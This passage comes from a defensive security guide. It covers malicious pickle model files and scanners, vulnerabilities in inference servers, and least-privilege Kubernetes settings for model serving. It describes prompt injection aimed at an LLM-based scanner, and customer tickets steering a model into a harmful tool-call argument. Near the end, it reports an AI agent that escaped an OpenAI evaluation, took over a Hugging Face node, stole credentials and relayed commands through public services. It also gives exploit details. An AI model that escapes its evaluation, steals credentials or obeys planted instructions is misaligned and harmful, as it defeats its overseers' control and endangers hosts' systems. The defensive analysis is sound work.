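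F1 combines missed files and false alarms in one score, where 1 is the best. It is twice the number of malicious files caught, divided by the sum of that doubled count, the false alarms and the misses. ModelScan caught 76 malicious files, missed 7 and raised about 37 false alarms, so its F1 is 152 ÷ (152 + 37 + 7), or 0.776.

This score overstates ModelScan's performance because it leaves out the 218 files that ModelScan couldn't scan. The rates in the table imply that nine of those files were malicious and 209 were harmless. A company that used ModelScan and rejected every file it couldn't scan would block about 246 of the 959 harmless models, or 26%, which is close to PickleScan's false-alarm rate.

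DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. The scores in the table are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that only printed a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes.

The language model also contradicted itself in seven of DITTO's 20 false alarms across the three runs, describing the file as harmless and then labelling it malicious. An attacker could put instructions in the file for the language model to ignore the danger. DITTO caught the one such attempt that the researchers describe, but one case is little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

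Two different test sets are called PickleBench, one by Qin and colleagues and the other by Pradhan and colleagues. The second contains 3,000 malicious models, which Pradhan and colleagues made by adding attacks to harmless ones. DITTO's perfect detection rate therefore doesn't cover ShadowPickle. DITTO would probably miss the overwritten-module attack, because `OrderedDict` is on the allowlist it takes from PyTorch. Loading the model in a clean container should expose the attack, since the genuine `OrderedDict` gives an error when it receives a command as text.

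Another approach is to train a classifier, as Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) do in *SafePickle*. They count how often each opcode appears in a file and use the proportions to predict whether the file is malicious, which takes under a millisecond per file. But when they tested their best classifier on another team's models, it wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan did better on the same models, with an F1 of 0.87 against the classifier's 0.81.

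### Ten malicious files among 10,000

Malicious models are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a hub receives 10,000 pickle models, ten of them malicious, and a scanner catches all ten. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1%. This is how the alerts compare at that rate and at DITTO's:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,990 harmless files | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time at 10 minutes each |
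|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1% | 2,507 | 2,517 | 1 in 252 | 420 hours |
| 0.7% | 70 | 80 | 1 in 8 | 13 hours |

DITTO would take almost 12 hours to scan the 10,000 files and PickleScan about 34 minutes, but the extra computer time matters much less than 400 hours of a reviewer's work.

A reviewer who sees 251 false alarms for every real one is likely to stop reading them carefully, which Liu and colleagues call a "cry wolf" effect. They add that many of the functions attackers can use have harmless-sounding names, so even a careful user may approve one.

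The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which files the researchers test. In different studies, PickleScan gave these results:

| Harmless models in the test | Share that PickleScan flagged |
|---|---|
| 3,000 popular text models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged | 0% |
| The models collected to test PickleBall | 7% |
| 706 models, mostly ones without a Hugging Face scan result | 25.1% |
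| The 959 models in DITTO's test | 28.7% |
| 648 models that Ohayon and colleagues collected | 100% |

The 0% is unsurprising because Hugging Face's scanners include a version of PickleScan. The 25.1% may be too high for typical models, since the set included 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe. The studies may also have treated PickleScan's "suspicious" verdict differently. A company should therefore measure the rate on its own models before choosing a scanner.

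False alarms may hardly matter to a small company. If the ticket team brings in 20 pickle models a year, a 25.1% rate means about five alerts, and an engineer can investigate each one properly.

### When to scan, and what a clean result allows

The first scan should happen when a file enters the artifact store or the internal mirror, before a training or evaluation job opens it.

The scanner should run in a container without credentials, because it reads hostile files. This applies to DITTO too, because it uses PyTorch's code to unpack them. By default, DITTO also sends the recorded steps to an outside language-model service. A company with confidential models could produce the record in an isolated container and analyse it with a language model on its own machines.

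The team should save each result with the file's digest, the scanner version and the date, and repeat the scan whenever the scanner's rules change. A file that passed PickleScan in August 2025 may fail, unchanged, with the version released that September. At the speed in DITTO's test, PickleScan can rescan a hundred stored models in well under a minute.

If a new scan flags a model already in use, its code may have run, so deleting the file isn't enough. The team should also replace any credentials accessible to containers that loaded the model, and check what else the code might have changed.

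A clean scan shouldn't give a model extra permissions. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are open source, so an attacker can keep changing a malicious file until it passes all three, then publish it. If the ticket company let pods with scanned models read every bucket, but limited pods with unscanned models to their own, a malicious file that passed the scan would get the wider access.

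## Attacks through the model server's network interfaces

Suppose the ticket company has replaced `labels.pkl` with plain text, keeps its weights in safetensors and verifies every file before the server starts. An attacker may still be able to take over the server by sending it data over a network. The data can arrive through a management interface, through a connection meant for the server's own processes, in an ordinary request, or in text that the model generates. These attacks don't need to change the stored model, so its digests and signature still match.

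### Interfaces that load models

Many model servers have a management interface that lets operators load, replace or remove models without a restart. If it accepts the address of a new model, anyone who can reach it has roughly the same power as someone who can write to the artifact store. The attacker can host the files on their own machine, without access to the company's bucket. The init container doesn't check those files because it finished before the server started.

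In 2023, the security company Oligo found that the management interface of TorchServe, a model server from the PyTorch project, accepted connections from other machines by default, required no login and would fetch a model from any address. TorchServe's model archives can contain Python code, so a stranger could run arbitrary code on the server. The project archived TorchServe in August 2025 and plans no more security patches, so companies that still use it should move to another server.

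Triton has a safer default. NVIDIA's *Model Management* describes three settings for how the server handles changes to its model folder:

| Setting | When Triton loads models | Who can change what it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `NONE` (the default) | At start-up | Someone who can change the files before a restart |
| `EXPLICIT` | When a client asks | Someone who can reach the loading interface |
| `POLL` | When it notices a change in the folder | Someone who can write to the folder |

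With `NONE`, a request to load or unload a model returns an error. This suits the ticket classifier because each new version gets a new pod.

A server that holds dozens of models may need `EXPLICIT`, because restarting it to change one model would interrupt the others. NVIDIA tells operators who allow models to be changed while the server runs to give only trusted parties access to the loading interface. NVIDIA's PyTriton, a Python interface to Triton, can require a token for management requests, according to its documentation. Operators should give that token to the release pipeline but not to programs that only request predictions.

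### Processes that unpickle each other's messages

The ticket classifier fits on one GPU, but larger models often need several processes on several machines, which constantly send each other work and results. Pickle makes these exchanges easy to program in Python. For example, the popular messaging library ZeroMQ has a Python function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

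If the socket (the connection point on which a process receives messages) accepts connections from anyone, an attacker doesn't need a malicious model file. The attacker can send a malicious pickle as a message, and it can run code as soon as the server reads it.

Lumelsky (2025) reports in *ShadowMQ* that Oligo found unsafe combinations of ZeroMQ and pickle in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular, as well as in vLLM and SGLang. The mistake spread because developers copied code between projects. The Hacker News (2025) traces the mistake to CVE-2024-50050, a flaw in Meta's framework for its Llama models. Meta fixed its own code by replacing pickle with a JSON-based format, but this did not fix the copies already in other projects.

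More cases followed in 2026. Orca Security found two in SGLang, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another. LightLLM (NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail*), KTransformers (OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026)) and LMDeploy (VulnCheck's *LMDeploy remote code execution via unsafe pickle deserialization*) had similar flaws:

| Server | Record | Feature that exposes the flaw |
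|---|---|---|
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Generating images or other media, and splitting one model's work between machines |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | Backups for models whose parts run on different GPUs |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-26220 | Separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers |
| KTransformers | CVE-2026-26210 | A scheduler that runs as a separate process |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | Separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers |

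These features are mostly for large deployments, so a company that runs a small model on one GPU can often avoid the flaws by leaving them off. An engineer can check that they are off by listing the ports the running server listens on and identifying the purpose of each.

LMDeploy unpickled each message before checking that it was of the expected type, so the check came too late. VulnCheck also notes that a caller could tell the server which machine to connect to for these messages. Because the server opens the connection, a firewall that blocks incoming connections to the socket wouldn't stop this attack, but limiting the pod's outgoing connections could.

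### LMCache and its Kubernetes example

LMCache stores intermediate results from servers such as vLLM so that the servers don't process the same text twice. It can run inside a single vLLM process, where it opens no port of its own, or as a separate server that several processes share. On October 7, 2026, JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in the separate server with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), anyone who could connect to the server could run code on it without logging in.

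By default, LMCache accepts connections only from its own machine. But the project's example Kubernetes deployment made it listen on every network interface, so operators who copied the example exposed the server to other machines. The official container images ran LMCache as root, the most powerful account in the container, so an attacker's code would start with the same privileges.

LMCache's messages were in MessagePack, a compact format for simple data, but one special type of value inside them held a pickle (OffSeq, *LMCache*, 2026). A reviewer who saw only the outer format could easily have thought the messages were safe.

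No patched version existed when JFrog published its findings. OffSeq reported on October 16 that version 0.5.6 fixes the flaw by removing pickle and accepting only MessagePack types on a fixed list. The examples now listen only on the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root. The new version changes the message format, so engineers should upgrade the cache server and everything that connects to it at the same time.

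OffSeq does not mention a new login check, so it makes sense to keep the port private after upgrading. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user reported that LMCache gave strangers access to other tenants' cached data, but The Hacker News found no confirmation from the maintainers. If the report is right, a safer message format alone would not protect private text in the cache.

### A remote worker without pickle

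Memory errors, like unpickling, can let an attacker run code on the server. llama.cpp, a popular C and C++ program for running models in the GGUF format, has an optional worker that lets other machines use its host's memory and processor. The worker accepts tensors and instructions over the network without a login.

ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reproduces the US vulnerability database's description of a flaw in this worker. An instruction to copy data into a tensor with no elements could make the worker write outside the memory reserved for it. Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) explains that the worker skipped its check on where the data would go because the tensor had no elements.

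NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes an earlier flaw in the same worker that also involved a zero. When the field that identifies a tensor's memory was set to zero, the worker skipped every check on the tensor's boundaries. An attacker can deliberately send a zero, which programmers often treat as a harmless special case.

llama.cpp's documentation already called the worker "fragile and insecure" and told users not to run it on an open network. The newer flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657, and only on machines that run the worker. Internal networks are a poor substitute for a login here, since an attacker who has broken into any other machine on the network may be able to connect.

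### An image that reveals a memory address

An attacker may not need access to an internal port, because ordinary requests also contain complicated data. A model that accepts pictures or video needs decoders to turn compressed files into numbers. These decoders are often large C or C++ libraries, and they run before the model does.

*CVE-2026-22778* (MITRE, 2026) describes a vulnerability in vLLM that combined two flaws. When someone sent an invalid image, the image library raised an error that included a memory address, and vLLM returned the error text to the sender. Separately, a crafted JPEG 2000 image could make the decoder write past the end of its reserved memory.

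The second flaw is hard to exploit alone because the operating system puts data at unpredictable addresses. A seemingly minor error message can make the attack practical by leaking an address, which reduced the possibilities here from about four billion to about eight. If every wrong guess crashed the server and reloading the model took 10 minutes, eight attempts would take 80 minutes, compared with about 76,000 years for four billion.

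Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker needs no login or user action, and can deliver the file by sending vLLM a video URL. According to GitLab, one of the server's request paths allowed the attack before authentication, so requiring an API key would not necessarily have prevented it. Servers without a video model were not affected. The flaw was present from vLLM 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

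The ticket classifier accepts only text, so the company can reject requests that contain media or links to media. If it later wants to accept customers' screenshots, it could decode them in a separate container that has no credentials and pass only the pixels to the model server. The decoder might still have flaws, but an attacker who exploited one would gain much less than by exploiting a flaw in the model server. The company should also keep public error messages short and generic, and record the details in an internal log.

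Some request flaws don't involve media. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) covers a flaw in llama.cpp's own server, which can unload an idle model to save memory. If the operator had turned this feature on, a request that arrived during unloading could make the server use memory it had already released, and an attacker might then run code. In vLLM, until version 0.30.0 fixed the problem in September 2026, a malformed value in one request could crash the engine if it used LMCache's separate server. An attacker could keep the service offline by repeating the request, but couldn't run code that way.

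### Text written by the model

Language models can use tools, which are functions that a program offers to the model. To call one, the model writes the function's name and arguments as text, and the server's parser turns that text into values that a program can use.

Suppose the ticket company adds an assistant with a tool called `reopen_ticket`, which takes a ticket number. The model writes `48213`, and the parser has to convert that text into a number. vLLM's parser for the Qwen3-Coder family of coding models normally chose the conversion based on the type in the tool's definition. If it didn't recognise the type, it passed the text to Python's `eval`.

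For `48213`, this gives the right number. But `eval` runs its input as code, so an attacker who could get the model to write a harmful expression could run it on the server.

According to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, this flaw, CVE-2025-9141, could be exploited only if the operator had turned on automatic tool calling and selected this parser, and a tool had a parameter whose type was missing or unrecognised. The parser entered vLLM in July 2025, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*. The maintainers disclosed the flaw on August 20 and fixed it the same day in version 0.10.1.1.

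Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw important instead of critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. That is reasonable for someone who sends requests directly to vLLM. With the ticket assistant, however, the ticketing system logs in and then forwards text from strangers, so a customer could attack without an account on the model server. The customer could write instructions in a ticket that cause the model to produce a particular argument. The attack would also require one of the company's own tools to have an unrecognised type, which makes it harder.

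Code that handles model output should therefore treat it like text from an unknown user. A parser can convert numbers and dates with functions made for those types, or use Python's `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts plain values such as numbers and lists but rejects function calls. The parser should return an error for any type it doesn't recognise. After the server has parsed the call, `reopen_ticket` should still check that the customer owns ticket 48213 before reopening it.

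### Putting a gateway in front

A gateway receives requests from clients, checks who sent them and forwards the acceptable ones to the model server. For the classifier, it could accept requests only from the ticketing system, only on the prediction path, and only with a single text field of limited length. It would then reject management requests, unexpected media and calls to paths that the company didn't know the server had.

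The gateway can't recognise every dangerous value in an allowed field, and network rules have to stop other pods from bypassing it.

A misplaced reverse proxy can let outside requests bypass a login check. Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) reports a flaw in GPUStack, an open-source program for managing GPUs and the models on them, that gave anyone administrator access if a reverse proxy ran on the same machine. This kind of mistake can happen when a program trusts connections from its own machine, because a proxy there makes every outside request look local. Engineers should test a new gateway by sending a request from outside without credentials and confirming that it fails.

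Gateways also need patches. LiteLLM, a gateway for calling many companies' language models, stores the keys for those services in one place, so an intruder could gain access to all of them. *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in October 2026 that users needed to patch LiteLLM immediately. The ticket company's model runs on its own machines, so its gateway doesn't need keys for outside models and shouldn't have any.

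### Securing traffic between processes

If all the server's processes run in one pod, the company can set their sockets to listen only on the local address, which other pods can't reach. If the processes run on several machines, the company can put them on a private network and require encrypted connections in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. The receiver should reject an unknown sender before reading the message.

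JFrog advised LMCache users that a firewall alone lowers the risk, but that any machine still able to connect can run code. An attacker who takes over one trusted worker could use it to attack the rest, and authentication would not stop this either, because the worker has a valid identity.

Replacing pickle helps even when the sender is hostile. Processes usually exchange a few known kinds of message, such as a request number, a list of tokens or a block of tensor data, so developers can define the fields and limits for each kind and reject everything else. JSON and MessagePack work for simple values, and safetensors can hold tensors. The receiver still has to check sizes and addresses, as the llama.cpp flaws show.

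The ticket company can't easily rewrite vLLM or SGLang, but it can prefer servers whose internal messages don't use pickle, turn off features that use it, and check which kinds of message a new feature adds before enabling it.

### How long operators have to patch

| Flaw | Public disclosure | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM tool-call parser | August 20, 2025 | Same day |
| LMCache separate server | October 7, 2026 | Available by October 16 |
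| llama.cpp remote worker | November 26, 2026 | November 24, two days earlier |

LMCache users had no fixed release to install for up to nine days. A company in that position needs another way to reduce the risk, such as closing the port or running the cache inside vLLM. Testing these options beforehand is worthwhile, because turning off a shared cache may make the service too slow.

Attackers exploit such flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists the GPUStack flaw among those with known attacks. MITRE's record for the vLLM image flaw listed no exploitation on February 3, 2026, a day after publication, and Faisal found no reported attacks on the llama.cpp worker three days after its flaw was disclosed. These early checks are weak evidence that it's safe to wait, particularly since operators may not notice an attack. JFrog's advisory for LMCache, for example, gave them no way to tell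 whether someone had already broken in.

Engineers should patch a containerised server by rebuilding its image. A library updated only inside the running container is lost when Kubernetes replaces that container from the old image. The rebuild should also update the server's dependencies, because vLLM's image flaw involved a third-party decoder.

Rebuilding with the newest version can introduce a different attack. On October 21, 2026, a week after Fadilpašić's report, attackers used LiteLLM's official release process to publish version 1.107.0 with code that stole credentials. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean-language account, explains that this process also signed the package. Several image tags, including `latest`, pointed to the malicious version for about two and a half hours.

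The ticket company should therefore choose the exact version that fixes a flaw, test it and deploy the resulting image by digest. Pinning a version prevents an unplanned upgrade, though it wouldn't have protected someone who deliberately chose 1.107.0 that day. An isolated test without real credentials might have revealed the theft before production, and would at least have given the malware less to steal.

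Suriq advises GPUStack users to also revoke any API keys they don't recognise and replace their cloud secrets after upgrading to version 2.2.2. Otherwise, an attacker who created an administrator key before the upgrade could keep using it.

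## Least privilege for the container that loads the model

Signatures, safer formats and scanners make it less likely that hostile code will run in the ticket classifier's pod, but none of them rules it out. Least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access its job requires, limits what hostile code can do if it runs. The classifier needs only the model's files, a GPU and incoming tickets, and it returns team names.

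### What an ordinary pod holds

A pod with default settings has access to much more than that. Code in the model server can often use the credentials the pod downloaded the model with. It can probably also read a token for the Kubernetes API, because Kubernetes puts one in every container unless an engineer turns this off. The cloud provider's metadata address may give out the node's credentials, which can be more powerful than the pod's.

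The container's disk is usually writable, so an intruder can install tools or alter the server's program. Many images run as root, and the pod can normally connect to any address on the internet and to most services in the cluster. DevToCash's *AI Agent Sandbox on Kubernetes* (2026), a guide to running scripts that AI agents write, lists similar weaknesses in an agent's pod, along with keys for outside services.

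An intruder can use any of this without exploiting another software flaw. Some of it may be of little use, since a new Kubernetes service account has almost no permissions. But teams add permissions over time, often to fix an unrelated problem.

### Workload identity

A downloader can log in to cloud storage with a stored key, which works until someone replaces it, or with a workload identity, which gives it short-lived credentials based on what it is. AWS's *Deploy models from local NVMe storage using kubectl* shows how to set up a workload identity for an inference service. It works like this:

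1. An administrator creates a service account, which is an identity that Kubernetes assigns to pods, and links it to a role in the cloud account.
2. When a pod starts, the cluster gives it a signed token that contains the service account's name and namespace.
3. The downloader sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature and compares both names with the role's trust policy.
4. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials with the role's permissions.

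AWS warns against wildcards in the trust policy. A rule that matches any service account in any namespace would let every pod in the cluster assume the role.

KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with a saved model on S3* supports both methods and recommends the role. The role's main advantage is that stolen credentials soon expire. Expiry doesn't help while the attacker's code is still running in the container, because the code can request new credentials. Deleting the service account doesn't help immediately either, because running pods keep their credentials until they restart, according to AWS. After a break-in, the company should remove the role's permissions and replace the pods.

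### Separating the download from the server

The safest common design divides the work between two containers:

1. An init container receives a short-lived identity that can read only this model's folder in the artifact store.
2. It downloads the files, verifies their signature and digests, and exits.
3. Kubernetes starts the model server, which mounts the files read-only and has no storage credentials.

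The container that loads the model never has the credentials, which are kept in a separate container, so a malicious file can't steal them when it runs.

Kubernetes assigns a service account to a whole pod. AWS warns that the server, the init containers and any sidecars (helper containers that run beside the server) all inherit the account's permissions. If an engineer follows the three steps above with an ordinary service account, the server will probably still have access to the bucket.

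On AWS, the engineer can avoid this by defining the token file manually and mounting it only in the init container. The ticket company uses Google Cloud, where containers usually get their identity from a metadata address that the whole pod can reach. The simplest solution on Google Cloud is to download the model in a separate pod with its own service account. That pod writes the files to a disk and exits, and the server's pod then mounts the disk read-only. The company must make sure no other pod can write to the disk afterwards.

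KServe's less secure method, a stored key, has an advantage here because the key goes to the container that does the download, and the server doesn't automatically receive it. A role's credentials expire, but the server can use them too. Getting both protections takes extra work with either method.

### How real deployments differ

Many model servers can download their own models from a public hub at start-up. The process that loads the model then also needs internet access and, for a private model, a token. KServe can download models in an init container, but it also has a model agent that downloads them while the server runs. The agent's credentials then stay in the pod for as long as the pod exists.

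Teams also share service accounts. If a deployment doesn't specify one, AWS's inference software uses the namespace's default account, so any permission added to that account for one service also applies to the others that use it. AWS recommends a dedicated account for each workload. Yet in its own example, the pod that copies models onto a node runs as the default account, so it can read a private bucket only if that account or the node has access.

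A Kubernetes operator can also give users access to a powerful service account. AWS's operator creates pods on users' behalf, so anyone who can request an inference service can run it under any service account the operator accepts. AWS limits this by requiring an administrator to label each permitted account. The operator checks that the label exists but not who added it, so administrators must also stop ordinary users from editing service accounts.

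One AWS example caches the model on the node's own disk to save time. Its init container skips the download if it finds any file in the model folder. The example doesn't explicitly make the server's mount read-only. If the server can write to the folder, a malicious model could change the cached files, and every later pod on that node would load them. The init container should verify cached files exactly as it verifies downloaded ones.

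### Access to every bucket or to one folder

AWS Labs' *Configure inferenceService to Access AWS Services from KServe* gives the model server's service account the ready-made `AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess` policy, which covers every bucket in the AWS account. A second policy lets the pod read the account's private container images. The guide recommends a stricter policy for production, but people often copy the example command unchanged.

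Suppose the ticket company ran the classifier on AWS and kept about 20 TB of data in one account. This is what a malicious file in the server could read under each policy:

| Data | Size | Read-only access to every bucket | Access to `ticket-classifier/v7/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 of the classifier | 14 GB | Yes | Yes |
| The six earlier versions | 84 GB | Yes | No |
| Other teams' models | 2 TB | Yes | No |
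| Archive of customers' tickets | 400 GB | Yes | No |
| Database backups and logs | 17.5 TB | Yes | No |

The narrow policy exposes 0.07% of the data. The broad policy might expose somewhat less than the table shows, because some buckets may have their own rules that deny access, and the role may be unable to decrypt some objects.

AWS's guidance on this is inconsistent. In its inference guide, AWS tells administrators to limit access to one bucket and prefix, then accepts `AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess` as an alternative to full access. Read-only access stops an intruder from replacing models but not from stealing the ticket archive, which would probably harm the company more than a bad version 8.

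AWS's example of a narrow policy limits which objects the pod can read, but lets it list the names of all objects in the bucket. Those names may reveal customers or unreleased products. Adding a condition on `s3:prefix` limits the listing to the folder the pod can read.

A policy that covers only one version has to change with every release. A policy that covers all of `ticket-classifier/` is easier to maintain, but it would also expose the withdrawn version 5, which had memorised account numbers. The company should either have its release pipeline update the policy or move withdrawn versions out of that path.

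If the credentials can read only the current version of the model, an intruder can use them to read only what is already in the server's memory. A team that has time for only one improvement should therefore narrow the access policy rather than separate the download from the server.

### The same file in two pods

The default pod in this comparison follows the AWS Labs example and runs as root. The restricted pod gets its model from a separate download pod and uses the settings described in the next three subsections.

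| What the malicious code tries to do | Default pod | Restricted pod |
|---|---|---|
| Read other data in cloud storage | Can read every bucket in the account | Has no credentials |
| Use the Kubernetes API | Can do whatever the service account can | Has no token |
| Get the node's credentials | Often succeeds | Can't reach the metadata address |
| Change the model on disk | Succeeds if the volume is writable | Fails |
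| Change the server's program | Succeeds until the container restarts | Fails |
| Connect to other pods | Can reach most of them | Can't open connections |
| Send data to the internet | Can reach any address | Can't open connections |
| Read incoming tickets | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read the weights | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Change the classifier's answers | Succeeds | Succeeds |

### Settings inside the container

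Five of the restrictions take only a few lines in the pod's specification:

```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: server
    securityContext:
      runAsNonRoot: true
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
```

The first setting removes the Kubernetes token. A model server rarely needs to call the Kubernetes API, so this usually breaks nothing. The setting doesn't remove the token for cloud storage, which AWS adds separately.

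With `runAsNonRoot`, Kubernetes refuses to start the container as root. A process running as an ordinary user can't normally change the libraries that root installed, and it has fewer ways to attack the node's kernel. Setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` stops a program from gaining more rights than the process that started it, so an ordinary user can't become root through `sudo`.

Linux also divides root's powers into separate permissions called capabilities. Containers normally start with several, including one that lets a program build its own network packets, which can help it impersonate another machine. A model server that only reads files and answers requests should work without any capabilities.

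A read-only root filesystem stops an intruder from altering the server's program or leaving tools beside it. Many servers need to write temporary files, such as compiled GPU code, so the engineer has to provide a small writable volume. An intruder can still run programs from that volume or directly from memory, so this setting mostly just slows them down.

Some images fail with these settings because they were built to run as root. An engineer should test the changes with the real model, since a server may start normally and then fail when the first request makes it write to a cache.

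### Blocking the metadata address

Trinh and Nguyen (2023), in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service*, found that even a pod with very few privileges could get its node's AWS credentials. EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service, did not prevent this by default. The cluster also accepted those credentials as proof that the caller was the node, which could let an attacker reach other pods' accounts.

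Removing the AWS permissions from the node's role doesn't fully solve the problem, because the cluster still grants access based on the role's identity.

Trinh and Nguyen recommend setting the metadata service's hop limit to 1. The hop limit is how many network steps the service's reply can travel, and reaching a container normally takes one more step than reaching the node. With a limit of 1, the reply never reaches the container. The node must also require IMDSv2, the newer version of the service, because the limit doesn't protect the older version.

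This can break programs that depend on the metadata service, so an operator should find them first and give them workload identities. A firewall rule on each node is an alternative. Trinh and Nguyen also suggest putting untrusted services on separate nodes and limiting access to the cluster's API from the internet, which was open by default. Defaults differ between providers and change over time, so requesting the metadata address from inside a test pod is the surest check.

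### Denying outgoing connections by default

A Kubernetes network policy lists the connections that a pod can accept and open. The classifier needs to accept requests from its gateway, and it can reply to them without permission to open connections of its own, so a policy that allows only those requests would suit it.

DevToCash recommends blocking DNS as well. DNS translates names into network addresses, and a program can use it to leak data by looking up names that contain stolen text. An attacker who runs the DNS server for those names receives each lookup, even if the pod can't connect to that server directly.

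A network policy applies to the whole pod, including its init containers. If an init container downloads the model, the pod needs a route to cloud storage, and the server can use the same route later. Reed (2026), in *Instance Metadata and Egress Hardening Cheat Sheet*, warns that on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud a private route to storage still reaches storage in any cloud customer's account. Malicious code could use the attacker's credentials to upload customers' tickets to the attacker's bucket.

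The company can use a separate cloud policy to restrict the route to its own buckets. Downloading in another pod avoids the problem, because the server then needs no outgoing connections.

For their Kubeflow audit, Korczynski and Korczynski installed the platform on a test cluster using its standard instructions and found 19 resources without a network policy. These include six parts of Knative's serving system, two Istio gateways that route requests, and the two services that handle logins. The auditors rated the issue moderate.

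The figure of 19 slightly overstates the problem, because at least three of the resources belong to the test cluster rather than Kubeflow, and another is a security scanner. The auditors treat a missing policy, which isn't a flaw in itself, as a sign that nobody has worked out which connections a program needs. They recommend starting with a policy that denies all connections, then allowing the necessary ones.

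This finding is more serious when combined with the audit's critical finding, that two Kubeflow services trusted a username in a request header. A network policy that allowed connections only from the gateway would have stopped a compromised model server from connecting to those services and supplying another user's name.

Operators also need to test their network policies, because Kubernetes accepts and lists a policy even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce it.

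### Hugging Face in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz tested what a malicious model could reach in Hugging Face's hosted inference service. They copied GPT-2, changed its pickle file to run their code when loaded, and uploaded the altered model as a private model. According to *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, Hugging Face's scanner flagged the file, but the service loaded it anyway and the code ran as root.

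The pod ran on EKS and could reach the metadata address. The researchers obtained the node's credentials and used them to get a Kubernetes token with the node's permissions. With that token they could list the cluster's pods and read secrets, which might have given them access to other customers' models. A default permission on the node's role made the attack easier by letting them look up the cluster's name.

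Wiz found a similar problem in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications. Code that ran while the service built an application could overwrite other customers' container images, because all customers shared one internal registry without adequate access controls. Wiz recommended using the hop limit to restrict metadata access and requiring a login even for internal registries.

TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that, in the same project, the researchers got into Replicate and SAP AI Core as well as Hugging Face.

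Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the attack. It had also separated and strengthened the areas where models run, and begun using Wiz's software to monitor its cloud settings. It continued to allow pickle files because many people still used them.

The metadata address was involved in another attack, which Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing workers, and from there the intruder gained control of a node and collected cloud and cluster credentials. Trinh and Nguyen identify the intruder as an AI agent that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation, and say that it used the route they had described three years earlier.

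noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reports that Hugging Face blocked pods' access to the metadata address across the whole cluster only after this incident. The 2024 fixes apparently hadn't covered the dataset workers. A company that restricts only its model servers can leave the same weakness in the jobs that prepare data, train models or evaluate them.

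Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* explains that the node's cloud role was narrow, so AWS refused every attempt to change anything with it. But the intruder stole the credentials of a shared service account that, because of a configuration error, had full administrator rights in several clusters.

Tailscale, whose networking product the intruder also misused, reports that the compromised node could read a store of 136 secret keys. The company argues for short-lived credentials, or for a proxy that adds a credential to each request so that the program never holds it. Tailscale sells such a proxy, but the argument is sound, because an intruder who finds 136 long-lived keys can keep using each one until somebody replaces it.

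The intruder sent commands and data through well-known public services, including datasets on Hugging Face itself. When direct connections failed, it used a public application on the site as a relay. Neither blocking suspicious addresses nor allowing connections only to Hugging Face would have prevented this.

Hugging Face has since closed the routes by which the dataset ran code, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and added stricter admission controls.

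### Leaks through the model's own answers

The server has to read each ticket and hold the weights in memory, so malicious code in the server can read them too. Malicious code can also communicate without opening a connection. After Wiz's researchers broke into Hugging Face's service, they changed the code that returned the model's predictions. Ordinary questions still got normal answers, but when a request contained a secret keyword, the changed code ran a command and returned the output as the model's answer. Rules that restrict outgoing connections don't stop this, because the stolen data is in a reply that the pod is allowed to send.

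The gateway can limit how much each answer reveals. Suppose the company has eight support teams and the gateway rejects any reply that isn't exactly one of their names. Each answer then carries at most three bits, since three bits can distinguish eight possibilities. The classifier's 14 GB of weights contain 112 billion bits, so leaking all of them this way would take more than 37 billion requests.

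A 16-digit account number contains about 53 bits, so 18 answers would be enough to leak one. The attacker would need to see which team each ticket reached, which a customer might be able to tell from the signature on the reply.

Returning the model's scores as well as the team name would let malicious code leak data much faster, because it could hide data in the decimal places. A general chatbot has no short list of valid answers, so a gateway can do much less to restrict its output. The company can still remove account numbers and passwords from tickets before the tickets reach the model, which leaves less for malicious code to steal.

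## Isolating the container from the host and the GPU driver

The ticket classifier's restricted pod has no credentials and can't open network connections, but code running in it can still call the node's kernel and GPU driver. A flaw in either could give an attacker control of the node and every pod on it. A company can isolate the model server more strongly, for example by running it in a separate virtual machine, but the GPU complicates each option.

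### What a container separates and what it shares

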